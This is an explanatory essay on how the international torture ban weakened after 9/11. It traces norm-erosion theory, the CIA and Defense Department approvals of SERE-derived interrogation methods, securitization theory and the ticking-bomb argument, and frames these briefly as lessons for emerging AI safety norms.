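# How security pressure erodes established norms: the torture prohibition after 9/11 and what it suggests for AI safety norms

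## What is the torture prohibition, and what does it mean for a norm to weaken or die?

The torture prohibition is the rule of international law that forbids public officials from torturing anyone, for any reason, in peace or in war. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 both contain it, as does the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture sets it out most fully. The United States played a large part in drafting these documents. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government nonetheless authorized the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to interrogate prisoners using methods the rule prohibits, including waterboarding, and government lawyers wrote opinions defending those methods as legal.

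Political scientists had until then mostly studied how such rules arise and spread. The American case raised the question of whether a rule that nearly everyone takes for granted can lose its influence once leaders present a threat as exceptional. The answer matters for AI because shared expectations about how companies and governments may build, test, release or use powerful AI are far newer and much less settled than the ban on torture, and governments have begun to treat AI as a matter of national security.

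### What the treaty forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' 1984 *Convention against Torture* defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering inflicted intentionally and for a purpose, such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing someone, or discriminating against them. A public official must also inflict it, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. The definition therefore covers a police chief who knowingly lets officers beat a confession out of a suspect, if the pain is severe, but not a kidnapper who beats a hostage. It also excludes pain that comes only from lawful punishment.

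Much depends on that last condition. In *The Persistence of Torture*, a study of American interrogation in three conflicts since 1899, d'Ambruoso (2016) argues that nobody can say exactly how many hours of forced standing amount to torture, and that better drafting would not remove this vagueness because it is inherent in torture. The Convention also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture, but it requires them to criminalize only torture. An official accused of abuse therefore has good reason to argue that it was not torture.

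Article 2(2) allows "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" to justify torture, whether war, the threat of war, internal political instability or any other public emergency. Lawyers call such a duty non-derogable, meaning that no emergency permits a state to suspend it. Most human rights duties are weaker. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, lets a government suspend some of its obligations in a public emergency but lists seven articles that stay in force, including the one on torture. *Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) notes that most jurists also regard the prohibition as *jus cogens*, a peremptory rule of international law. Such a rule binds every state, including those that never ratified a treaty on the subject, and states cannot agree among themselves to set it aside.

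The torture ban has no exceptions, which limits how a government can defend breaking it. Kutz (2014) points out in *How Norms Die* that human rights law and the law of armed conflict generally prohibit extrajudicial killing but allow it when it is necessary to avert a deadly threat and proportionate to that threat. A government that kills a suspect can therefore plead necessity within the law, whether or not it is right about the facts, while one that tortures a suspect cannot, because the ban doesn't allow necessity as a justification. Schmidt and Sikkink count the lack of exceptions as part of the norm's core, so on their view a government that claims an exception is rejecting part of the norm itself, even if it accepts the rest. A government that wants to torture and still be seen as law-abiding can instead dispute the definition, arguing that what it did was not severe enough to count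 as torture.

### How norms arise, and where the theory stops

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct that people use to judge behaviour, which distinguishes it from a mere regularity. In Kutz's example, saying that people make eye contact when they talk implies a judgement of those who don't, whereas saying that people blink every two seconds while talking does not.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) give the standard account of where international norms come from in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They argue that observers can detect norms only indirectly, through the justifications people feel obliged to give. For example, the American government repeatedly explained why it needed to keep land mines in Korea, which it would not have had to do without an emerging norm against mines. They also keep a norm's strength separate from state behavior, so that researchers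 can ask whether the norm affects that behavior.

Their model, the norm life cycle, has three stages. In the first, a norm emerges as people with strong convictions, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard, usually through an organization that gives them a platform. The classic case is Henry Dunant, the Geneva banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Persuasion is slow. It took more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 for twenty states to give women the vote.

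The norm then reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink say this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it also depends on which states they are. After that point the norm cascades. About forty-eight more countries adopted women's suffrage in the next twenty years, many with no domestic movement pressing for it. States in this second stage imitate one another and respond to praise and censure because their leaders want legitimacy, belonging and esteem. In the last stage, internalization, the norm becomes so familiar that people stop debating it and conform almost automatically. Much of this happens through professional training and habit. Kutz, borrowing from the philosopher Michael Bratman, describes a fully internalized norm as a filter on deliberation, so that a hungry person walking past a market stall never even considers stealing the food.

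The torture ban fits this pattern reasonably well. Enlightenment writers such as Beccaria attacked torture, and the Lieber Code, the Union army's 1863 rules of war, prohibited it absolutely. The treaties came after 1945. By 2000 more than 120 countries had ratified the Convention against Torture, almost two-thirds of them in the 1990s, which looks very much like a cascade.

Finnemore and Sikkink's model does not explain how an internalized norm weakens. They do say that completing the cycle is not inevitable, that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that new norms must compete against established ones. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, says that the cycle stops at internalization and that scholars have paid far less attention to how norms die than to how people create them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*,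 trace the omission to the politics of the discipline. The scholars who took up norms in the late 1980s and 1990s were constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states do, and they worked among colleagues who denied that ideas had any independent effect. Stable norms helped the constructivists make their case, which continuing disputes over a norm seemed to weaken.

The torture case prompted the first revisions to the norm life cycle model. McKeown's *Norm regress* (2007) argued that senior members of the Bush administration had acted as "norm revisionists", and proposed a model of how an internalized norm becomes disputable again and loses influence over policy. García Iommi's *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) made regression a formal fourth stage of the cycle and dropped the assumption that internalization brings near-automatic compliance. Other scholars have since divided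 a norm's decline into steps, or doubted that it happens in the way the metaphor of death implies.

### How strong the ban looked in 2000

To say that a norm has weakened, one has to say how strong it was before, and there is no agreed gauge. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, observe that assessments vary with the concepts behind them and have often led to opposite conclusions about the same norm. Schmidt and Sikkink use four dimensions of robustness, and these are probably the most useful for the torture case because they keep words and deeds apart:

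- **Concordance** is belief in the norm's legitimacy, including the legitimacy of the bodies that monitor it. Treaty ratifications, and the opt-outs attached to them, are one measure.
- **Third-party reactions** are what others do about a violation: whether they criticize or punish it, ignore it, or applaud.
- **Compliance** is whether states actually follow the norm.
- **Implementation** is whether they have built it into domestic law and institutions that can restrain officials.

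The ban looked very strong on concordance. By 2000, 147 countries had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and none had specifically rejected the rule that the duty not to torture applies even in emergencies. (Trinidad and Tobago entered a reservation against the clause listing the articles that states may not suspend, but did not object to any particular article.) Schmidt and Sikkink find that only seven of the more than 120 parties to the Convention against Torture had opt-outs that could seriously undermine the treaty. Afghanistan, China, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia declined to recognize the competence of the Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors compliance. Botswana and the United States tied the treaty's terms to their own constitutions.

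The United States was otherwise a prominent sponsor of the ban. Its diplomats had worked to make the ban more precise and easier to enforce. The Reagan administration signed the Convention, although it generally disliked international restrictions. The first Bush administration sent the Convention to the Senate in 1990 and backed ratification. A bipartisan group of senators guided it through the Senate, and the United States ratified it in October 1994. Congress also passed a statute that makes torture a felony and allows federal courts to try alleged torturers for acts committed abroad.

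In its treaty reservation, the United States accepted the duty to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only as far as its Constitution already forbade it, through provisions such as the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The reservation was narrower than its critics sometimes suggest, but it mattered. Finland objected in February 1996 that a general reference to national law leaves the other parties unable to tell how far a state has committed itself, according to the compilation of treaty objections *United States of America*. Few governments made such objections before 2000, so the ban looked weaker when judged by third parties' reactions than when judged by belief in it.

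In October 1999, five years after ratifying the Convention against Torture, the United States filed its first report to the Committee against Torture. *Consideration of reports submitted by States Parties under article 19* (2000) endorsed the norm about as fully as a state could. It said that every act of torture under the Convention was a crime in American law, that no official, civilian or military, had authority to commit or order torture, and that exceptional circumstances could not justify it. It also ruled out a state of emergency or a superior's order as a legal basis for lesser forms of cruel treatment. The government added that it was the largest donor to the UN fund for victims of torture, having given more than $12.6 million by August 1999. Less than three years after the report was filed, Justice Department lawyers were arguing that the president could authorize torture.

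### The practice underneath

Reports by governments and non-governmental organizations in the 1990s showed that many states still tortured people, including states that had ratified all the relevant treaties. They also showed that few institutions could stop them. Schmidt and Sikkink weigh this record against the ratifications and call the global norm before 2001 only "somewhat robust".

The American record was also worse than the 1999 filing implied, and the government partly admitted this. Prison Legal News, in *Torture "Aberrational" in U.S.*, reported that the filing acknowledged police brutality, excessive force, physical and sexual abuse of prisoners, and poor oversight of police. But Harold Koh, then an assistant secretary of state, maintained that torture occurred only "in aberrational situations and never as a matter of policy". When the Committee considered the filing in May 2000,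 Amnesty International's *United States of America A Briefing for the UN Committee against Torture* (2000) raised concerns about torture and ill-treatment by American law enforcement officers.

Koh's phrase is hard to reconcile with the earlier history of American torture. Police in the United States fairly routinely used the "third degree", torturing suspects in station houses to get confessions, until the 1940s and 1950s. D'Ambruoso writes that American officers condoned, encouraged and taught the "water cure" during the Philippine-American War of 1899 to 1902. During the Cold War the CIA ran MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling minds and behaviour with drugs, hypnosis and other abuse. The agency drew on that research for its 1963 KUBARK interrogation manual, which covered sensory deprivation, drugs and forced standing. Forced standing makes prisoners feel that they are causing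 their own pain. CIA interrogators used such methods in Vietnam and defended them as milder than beatings.

The political scientist Darius Rejali, on whom both Kutz and d'Ambruoso draw, argues that because journalists, courts and monitors in democracies look for scars, interrogators there moved to techniques that leave none, which made the torture easier to deny. He also traces many of the methods Americans used after 2001 to slavery and British military punishment, more than to fascist or communist interrogation.

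Kutz thinks the United States had internalized the norm, at least from the 1980s. He credits fear of prosecution, military training that drilled the rules into interrogators, their professional pride in getting information without force, and the belief that American torture would lead to the torture of American prisoners of war. He also reads the Clinton administration's "extraordinary renditions", in which the United States handed captives to allies willing to torture them, as evidence for the norm, because officials wanted the information but would not have Americans do the torturing, and collected diplomatic assurances to keep their distance. D'Ambruoso thinks observers overrated the norm. Its vague definition let officials rename what they did, and he argues that its strictness made torture seem effective to people who believe that the side willing to break rules has an advantage in a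 dirty fight.

The two accounts mostly cover different periods. d'Ambruoso's cases are the Philippines, the CIA up to Vietnam, and the years after 2001, while Kutz's evidence comes mainly from the 1980s and 1990s. American institutions may have truly changed by then, but they may also have been tested less severely in those decades. Kutz distinguishes complying with a norm from being guided by it. A guest who would happily drink and drive complies if the host has run out of alcohol, but the norm does not guide him. The renditions suggest that officials were still willing to have prisoners tortured. They also suggest that, unlike the guest, officials felt some constraint, since they did not want Americans to do it in person. The fairest reading is that the ban had real force inside the military and the FBI, where training and the threat of prosecution backed it up, and that outsiders in 2000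 had little way of knowing how much pressure it would withstand.

### Violation, contestation, regress and death

People who discuss the torture case often run together four things that can happen to a norm.

A violation is an act that breaks a norm, but it does not necessarily weaken the norm. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, describes how the European human rights institutions found in the 1960s and 1970s that Greece had broken the ban on torture. To reach that finding, they had to define torture, and their definition later shaped the one in the 1984 Convention. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, a norm stays stable as long as the actors it applies to still call violations violations and compliance remains comparatively high, while constant violations that go uncondemned weaken it.

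Contestation is argument over a norm, either about whether it covers a given case (applicatory contestation) or about whether the norm itself is right (validity contestation). In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account, the argument over commercial whaling moved from how the ban should apply to whether there should be one, and this weakened the ban. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compares six cases, including torture, and also finds that norms are likely to weaken when challengers attack their core claims and to hold when the dispute is limited to application.

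This distinction is difficult to apply to torture. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggested in 2013 that an American breach might even strengthen the ban if the government justified it as a valid exemption. But the Convention recognizes no valid exemptions, so anyone who claims one is already disputing more than how the norm applies. Earlier research had classed the American position as a dispute over the norm's content and use, not its validity. Schmidt and Sikkink reject that reading and call the American conduct covert validity contestation, meaning that the United States attacked the core of the norm while still professing to obey it. Given Article 2(2), their description better fits the argument that a president could authorize torture in an emergency. It fits less well where officials argued only that a particular technique was not severe enough to count as torture, since every legal definition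 invites that kind of dispute.

Regress is a norm's loss of standing over time. People first take the norm for granted, then treat it as an open question, and finally stop letting it decide what they do. Kutz gives the small example of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state who closed the government's codebreaking office in 1929, remarking that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. Before long, the rule in practice was to avoid getting caught reading it.

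Death is the last stage of weakening, when a norm no longer guides choices and nobody mentions it when justifying them. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's *Norm Disputes* project treats the old norms that permitted slavery and privateering (licensing private ships to seize enemy vessels) as completely eroded. Such cases may be rare. *Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) argues that claims of norm death are usually mistaken, partly because scholars look at one norm in isolation from the larger structure around it and partly because they use compliance as the test. If the test is justification, the torture prohibition is not yet dead when a government tortures in secret, renames the methods and asks its lawyers for protection, because the government is still trying hard not to be seen breaking it.

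## How did the United States come to authorize interrogation methods it had prohibited?

After 11 September 2001, officials authorized the prohibited methods piece by piece over about fifteen months, mostly in secret, without Congress or the president repealing the ban on torture. Almost all of these officials relied on someone else for the hardest part of the decision. CIA officers relied on government lawyers to say what was legal, the lawyers relied on the CIA for the facts, and the White House relied on both.

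Most of the evidence comes from three official investigations. The CIA Office of Inspector General finished a secret review, *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*, in May 2004. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, approved in November 2008, deals mainly with the military. The committee's chairman, Levin, and its senior Republican, McCain, said in the *Levin-McCain Statement on Senate Armed Services Committee Report* (2008) that its staff had interviewed more than 70 people.

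The fullest account of the CIA's role is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). Its staff read more than six million pages of agency records but interviewed no CIA officials, because a criminal investigation was under way. Republican members published a dissent contesting the study's findings that the CIA had misled Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes them agreeing with an earlier judgment by John Brennan, who became CIA director in 2013, that the study was "not objective". The dated cables and emails that the study cites are firmer evidence than its conclusions about who misled whom.

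### Authority to detain

On 17 September 2001, six days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed a secret memorandum allowing the CIA to capture and hold people who posed a "continuing, serious threat" of violence to Americans or who were planning terrorist acts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, this gave CIA officers unprecedented freedom to decide whom to hold, on what evidence and for how long. The memorandum did not mention interrogation.

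The CIA's own rules still prohibited what it later did. Its handbook, updated in October 2001, ruled out torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and its policy was to follow the Army's interrogation manual. In early November, headquarters added that interrogation methods had to be broadly in line with what American courts accepted. But on 26 November, CIA lawyers circulated a draft memorandum about a "novel" defence under which officers who tortured could argue that it had been necessary to prevent imminent harm. They thought other states might be "very unwilling to call the U.S. to task" if torture saved thousands of lives. The CIA did not hold its first prisoner until four months later, so its lawyers began looking for legal protection before any CIA prisoner had refused to answer questions.

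In January 2002 President Bush's senior security advisers debated whether the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda and Taliban prisoners. A CIA lawyer warned on 1 February that, if they did, there would be "few alternatives to simply asking questions". On 7 February Bush decided that the Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and that captured Taliban did not qualify as prisoners of war. He also ruled out Common Article 3, which appears in all four Conventions and sets minimum standards of humane treatment. He still told the armed forces, but not the CIA, to treat prisoners humanely as a matter of policy and to follow Geneva's principles as far as military necessity allowed.

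The White House announced the Geneva decision and promised humane treatment, while the CIA's detention authority stayed secret. The Senate Armed Services Committee thought the decision did serious damage because it replaced a legal duty soldiers knew well with a policy open to interpretation. But the decision left the Convention against Torture and the federal torture statute in force, which is why the CIA later needed an opinion from the Justice Department.

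### From a training course to an interrogation plan

The methods came from Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE) training, which taught American soldiers to withstand the abuse they might suffer from captors who ignored the Geneva Conventions. Under controlled conditions, instructors stripped and hooded students, disrupted their sleep and put them in painful positions. Until the mid-2000s, the Navy's version of the course also included waterboarding. Some of the methods came from Chinese interrogators who had used them in the Korean War to extract false confessions. SERE students volunteered, were screened by doctors and psychologists beforehand, and could stop an exercise by saying a special phrase. The people who played the interrogators were usually not trained interrogators.

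In December 2001, more than a month before the Geneva decision, the Defense Department's top lawyers asked the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency (JPRA), which oversees the course, for information on the "exploitation" of prisoners. The Senate Armed Services Committee knew of no earlier request like it. At about the same time, the CIA commissioned James Mitchell, a psychologist from the Air Force's SERE programme, to write with his colleague Bruce Jessen about how al-Qaeda members resisted questioning. The 2014 study uses pseudonyms for both men. Neither had worked as an interrogator or had special knowledge of al-Qaeda. Mitchell had read research on "learned helplessness", the passivity that can follow suffering a person cannot control, and he theorized that a prisoner in that state might cooperate. The CIA later defended hiring them by saying that nobody else had comparable expertise in what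 it called non-standard interrogation.

Their chance came when Pakistani authorities, working with the CIA, captured Abu Zubaydah in late March 2002. He was shot in the raid. CIA officers believed he was a senior al-Qaeda figure who knew details of coming attacks. But a 2006 agency assessment concluded that earlier reporting had "miscast" him and that al-Qaeda had rejected his 1993 request to join.

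On the day of the capture, CIA lawyers discussed readings of the torture statute that might give interrogators more latitude. The agency chose to hold the detainee at a secret site in another country rather than at an American military base, partly because it would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross if he were held at a base. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Bush approved the transfer on 29 March without the usual deliberation between departments.

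FBI agents questioned Abu Zubaydah first, and he gave them information, though not about any imminent attack. The CIA kept him in isolation from 18 June to 4 August, and nobody questioned him during those 47 days. The agency later told the public that it had been forced to develop new methods because he had stopped cooperating in June.

### The approval of August 2002

At meetings at CIA headquarters in early July, Mitchell proposed twelve techniques from the SERE course, including slaps, slamming a prisoner against a wall, confinement in a small box, stress positions, sleep deprivation, mock burial and waterboarding. In waterboarding, interrogators strap a prisoner to a sloping bench and pour water over a cloth on his face, so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA came to call the methods it adopted "enhanced interrogation techniques".

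A CIA lawyer drafted a letter asking Attorney General John Ashcroft to promise in advance not to prosecute anyone who used such methods. In the draft, the lawyer conceded that the torture statute would prohibit them unless interrogators could plead necessity or self-defence. No record shows that the CIA sent the letter, but the draft suggests that at least one of the agency's lawyers thought the methods were illegal on an ordinary reading of the law.

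The decisions then came quickly:

- **13 July:** CIA lawyers presented the techniques to officials from the National Security Council and the Justice Department. Among them was John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch in practice. Yoo advised that the statute would not prohibit the methods.
- **17 July:** Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked for a delay until Ashcroft had given an opinion.
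- **24 and 26 July:** Ashcroft approved the techniques orally, and waterboarding two days after the rest.
- **31 July:** Rice told the CIA's deputy director that she would not object if Ashcroft found the techniques legal.
- **1 August:** OLC issued a secret opinion allowing ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, along with a broader opinion on what counts as torture.
- **2 August:** The National Security Council's legal adviser told the CIA that its director, George Tenet, had policy approval to proceed.

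OLC took its facts from the CIA and did not check them. The agency told the lawyers that its interrogators believed Abu Zubaydah was withholding critical threat information. But the interrogation team had written in a cable that its aim was to become confident that he was *not* holding anything back. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, the agency also told OLC that interrogators would not repeat the techniques many times. In 2003, interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, at least 183 times.

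How much Bush knew is still unsettled. CIA records show no briefing of the president on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then, interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners who would undergo them. Tenet told the inspector general in 2003 that he had never discussed the techniques with Bush, but Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had discussed them with Tenet in 2002 and personally approved them. John Rizzo, then the CIA's acting general counsel, disputes this in his own memoir, and the agency admits that its records are incomplete. The records do show that the CIA prepared talking points for a presidential briefing, removed waterboarding from them after comments from Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and then learned that there would be no briefing.

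Accounts also conflict on what Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, knew. Rice told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he took part in the 2002 review of the CIA's plans. CIA records indicate that the White House had specifics withheld from him and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, until September 2003. Rumsfeld may have attended meetings about the programme without learning exactly what it involved. Powell's exclusion looks deliberate, because an internal CIA email of July 2003 recorded White House concern that he would "blow his stack" if he found out.

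### Guantanamo, Afghanistan and Iraq

The military drew on the same training course. In July 2002 the Defense Department's lawyers asked JPRA for a list of the pressures that instructors put on students, and one of the lawyers later confirmed that a purpose was to "reverse engineer" the techniques. JPRA gave the same material to another government agency. In September staff from the prison at the American naval base in Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, attended SERE training at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Two of them then drafted a list of new interrogation methods. One recalled increasing pressure to "get 'tougher'" and thought a proposal without coercive techniques would not get far.

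On 2 October, Jonathan Fredman, a lawyer in the CIA's counterterrorism centre, also met staff at Guantanamo and gave them advice close to OLC's secret reasoning. According to the minutes, he said that what counted as torture was "basically subject to perception".

Nine days later Guantanamo's commander, Major General Michael Dunlavey, formally asked for permission. Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, the base's legal adviser, wrote a legal analysis supporting the request and expected more senior lawyers to review it. Lawyers for the armed services objected, but William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, recommended fifteen of the eighteen techniques in a one-page memo. Beaver's was the only written legal opinion Haynes could name in support of his recommendation. Rumsfeld approved it on 2 December 2002, authorizing methods that included stress positions, stripping prisoners and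 exploiting their fear of dogs. In a handwritten note, Rumsfeld, who worked standing up, asked why prisoners could be made to stand for only four hours.

Rumsfeld withdrew the approval on 15 January 2003 under pressure from the Navy's general counsel, but his memo had already reached Afghanistan. The Senate Armed Services Committee followed the methods from there:

| When | Where | What happened |
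|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Afghanistan | An intelligence officer at Bagram, Captain Carolyn Wood, saw a presentation listing the techniques Rumsfeld had approved. Nine days after he withdrew them, a military lawyer recommended stripping prisoners and discussed using dogs. |
| From the start of the war, March 2003 | Iraq | A special operations task force used interrogation rules written for Afghanistan, which drew on Rumsfeld's memo. |
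| Summer 2003 | Abu Ghraib prison, Iraq | Wood, now in charge of interrogation there, proposed the task force's rules almost unchanged. |
| September 2003 | Iraq | SERE instructors joined in interrogations. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the American commander, authorized stress positions and dogs for all his forces. |

Sanchez removed many of these methods from the rules in October, but the new version was ambiguous about dogs.

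The United States accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied in Iraq, so Bush's decision about al-Qaeda and the Taliban offered no justification for using the methods there. They still reached Iraq through copied documents, reassigned officers and visiting trainers. The Senate Armed Services Committee called Rumsfeld's approval "a direct cause" of abuse at Guantanamo and a contributing cause in Afghanistan and Iraq. The evidence for this is strong for stripping, stress positions and dogs, which recur in one set of rules after another, but weaker for the other things guards did at Abu Ghraib. An Army investigation by Major General George Fay concluded that the imported practice of stripping prisoners had contributed to an environment that seemed to condone degradation. That finding does not establish that the rules ordered everything that followed.

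### The scale of the CIA programme

The CIA never compiled a full list of its prisoners. What it told Congress and the public differs from what investigators later found in its files:

| | CIA's account | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| People detained | Fewer than 100 | At least 119 |
| People subjected to the techniques | Less than a third of those detained | At least 39 |
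| People wrongly detained | 5, as of February 2006 | At least 26 |

In early 2009 an officer told the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, that the agency had held more prisoners than the 98 it had reported. According to the officer's note of the meeting, the officer was told to choose whatever date would keep the total at 98. The CIA replied in 2013 that the discrepancy was not "substantively meaningful" and that it had wrongly held "far fewer" than 26 people. The count of 26 is conservative. It includes only people who the CIA itself determined did not meet the standard in Bush's memorandum, and it leaves out those whose detention CIA officers disagreed about. One of the 26 was a man with an intellectual disability whom the CIA held solely to put pressure on a relative.

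Interrogators also went beyond what the lawyers had approved. They used the techniques on at least 17 prisoners without authorization from headquarters. The review by the CIA Office of Inspector General describes mock executions and threats with a handgun and a power drill. The agency put an inexperienced junior officer in charge of one secret prison, which the 2014 study calls COBALT, and kept few records there. In November 2002 a prisoner died at COBALT, apparently of hypothermia, after his captors had left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. Tenet issued formal rules on interrogation and confinement only in January 2003, after 40 of the 119 prisoners had entered custody. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, wrote in the foreword to the 2014 study that she had personally concluded that the CIA tortured prisoners "under any common meaning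 of the term".

Mitchell and Jessen had a conflict of interest. They devised the techniques, used them on prisoners, judged whether those prisoners were mentally fit for more, and assessed how well the programme was working. In 2005 they formed a company, and the CIA soon handed nearly all of the work over to it. The contract was worth more than $180 million if the CIA exercised every option, and the company had received $81 million when the CIA ended the contract in 2009. The CIA also agreed to protect the company and its employees from legal liability. By 2008 contractors made up 85 percent of the unit that ran detention and interrogation.

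### From secrecy to acknowledgement

The CIA told very few people in Congress about the techniques. It first briefed the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them, and told most of the committee's members nothing about them until September 2006. When the chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information after the first briefing, the CIA did not answer. The CIA Office of Inspector General, citing the agency's general counsel, reported that none of the congressional leaders who attended briefings in early 2003 expressed concern. The Senate committee reported in 2014 that the briefings had been inaccurate.

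The government continued to endorse the prohibition in public. In June 2003 Bush issued a statement for the United Nations day in support of torture victims, and the White House said that prisoners in American custody received humane treatment. These statements seemed so inconsistent with the CIA's orders that its officials asked whether the White House still supported the programme. On 29 July, about five weeks after Bush's statement, Tenet briefed a small group of senior officials, who privately approved continuing the programme, including repeated waterboarding.

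In late April 2004, CBS broadcast photographs from Abu Ghraib of American soldiers posing with naked and hooded prisoners. The administration treated the abuse as the work of a few soldiers. *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (Levin, 2009) later accused senior officials of trying to shift the blame onto low-ranking troops. A CIA officer told the Senate intelligence committee that the agency was "not authorized" to do anything like what the photographs showed, but by then it had already stripped prisoners and shackled them with their hands above their heads.

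The photographs exposed the military's conduct, but the CIA's programme remained officially secret. Newspapers obtained the broader of OLC's August 2002 opinions that June. The CIA suspended the techniques in the middle of the year, after its inspector general advised it to seek an updated legal opinion. It then resumed them case by case and obtained new opinions in May 2005. While the programme was still classified, CIA officials gave reporters selected and often inaccurate information about it. One official wrote in 2005, "We either get out and sell, or we get hammered." As press reports about secret prisons spread, host governments wanted them closed, and by March 2006 the CIA was running them in only one country.

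Bush acknowledged the programme in a speech on 6 September 2006, a few hours after the CIA first briefed the full Senate intelligence committee. He announced the transfer of fourteen prisoners from CIA custody to Guantanamo, defended the interrogations as lawful and necessary, and declined to describe the methods. He said that the United States does not torture and that he had not authorized it. By that day, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

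## How does presenting a threat as exceptional loosen a settled rule?

When President Bush acknowledged the CIA programme in September 2006, he called its methods tough, safe, lawful and necessary. The ban on torture has no exception for necessity, so calling the methods necessary could not excuse breaking it. But it could still persuade people that a rule made for ordinary times no longer fitted, as American officials had been arguing since the day of the attacks.

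### From threat to extraordinary measure

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, describes how such arguments work. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the three kept the traditional view that security concerns survival, but asked how people come to treat an issue as a matter of life and death. Their answer centres on speech, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* likens calling something a security threat to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words changes the situation.

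A speaker, usually someone in authority, first claims that something threatens the survival of a state or a way of life and that the danger is too urgent for normal procedures. Until an audience accepts this claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", as Léonard and Kaunert explain. If the audience accepts it, the speaker can take "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase that E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes from the 1998 book.

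The threat need not be imaginary. Al-Qaeda had just killed almost three thousand people. But a government that describes terrorism as a crime will turn to the police and the courts, while one that describes it as a war for survival can ask why the old rules should hold it back. Each step appears in what American leaders said and did in the year after the attacks, much of which d'Ambruoso collects:

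| Step | When and who | Words or action |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to survival | 20 September 2001, Bush to Congress | The terrorists wanted to "disrupt and end a way of life". |
| Urgency | 11 September 2001, Bush to his advisers | "Nothing else matters", and any barriers in their way were gone. |
| Acceptance by an audience | 14 September 2001, Congress | It authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. |
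| Extraordinary measures | 16 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney on television | The government would have to work "the dark side" and use "any means at our disposal". |
| | 25 January 2002, Alberto Gonzales to Bush | The "new paradigm" of this war made Geneva's strict limits on questioning prisoners obsolete. |
| | 26 September 2002, Cofer Black, who had led the CIA's counterterrorism centre, to Congress | "After 9/11 the gloves come off." |

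Bush's remark to his advisers comes from the memoir of Richard Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism adviser.

Buzan and Wæver thought three conditions help such claims succeed: the speaker uses the language of security, holds a position of authority, and points to something people already find threatening (Stritzel, 2007). All three held in September 2001, when about ninety percent of Americans approved of Bush's performance. The speakers also seem to have believed what they said. Roger Cressey, who worked on terrorist threats at the National Security Council, recalled that the country's leaders "convinced themselves that they were facing a ticking time bomb". Bush and Cheney had asked to see raw intelligence, much of which Cressey considered garbage.

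The theory fits the war better than the interrogations. Congress and the public accepted a war and a president with wide powers to fight it, but nobody asked them to accept waterboarding. The audience for that was a small circle of officials and lawyers who heard the argument in private. Gonzales's memo, which Cheney's lawyer David Addington probably drafted in large part, is therefore better evidence about the torture policy than any speech. It was not meant for the public, and it directly linked the novelty of the war to the questioning of prisoners. Officials also doubted that a wider audience would agree. Black warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, that media exposure of a secret prison "could inflame public opinion" against the United States and the host government. Secrecy let officials use the authority that public fear had given them without having to win public consent for the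 interrogations.

### The ticking bomb

The best-known argument for an exception, the ticking bomb, is older than the 9/11 attacks. In 1961 the law professor Charles Black imagined an atom bomb ticking in a city while the man who knew its location sat "grinning and silent" in a police station. General Albano Harguindeguy, a leading figure in Argentina's "dirty war" against opponents of its military regime, justified torture using the example of a bomb in an apartment building. Scheppele (2005) retells both examples in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* and says that Black is the only person she knows of who used the story without going on to justify torture in some cases. In January 2005 Tom Ridge, the outgoing homeland security secretary, told the BBC that torture "could happen" in extreme circumstances such as a nuclear threat.

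Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A bomb is in place and will kill many people unless officials find it soon.
2. They are holding the right person, and he knows where it is.
3. Nothing except torture will get the location out of him in time.
4. Under torture he will tell the truth, early enough for them to act on it.
5. Saving many lives matters more than sparing one guilty person from torture.
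6. Officials may therefore torture him.
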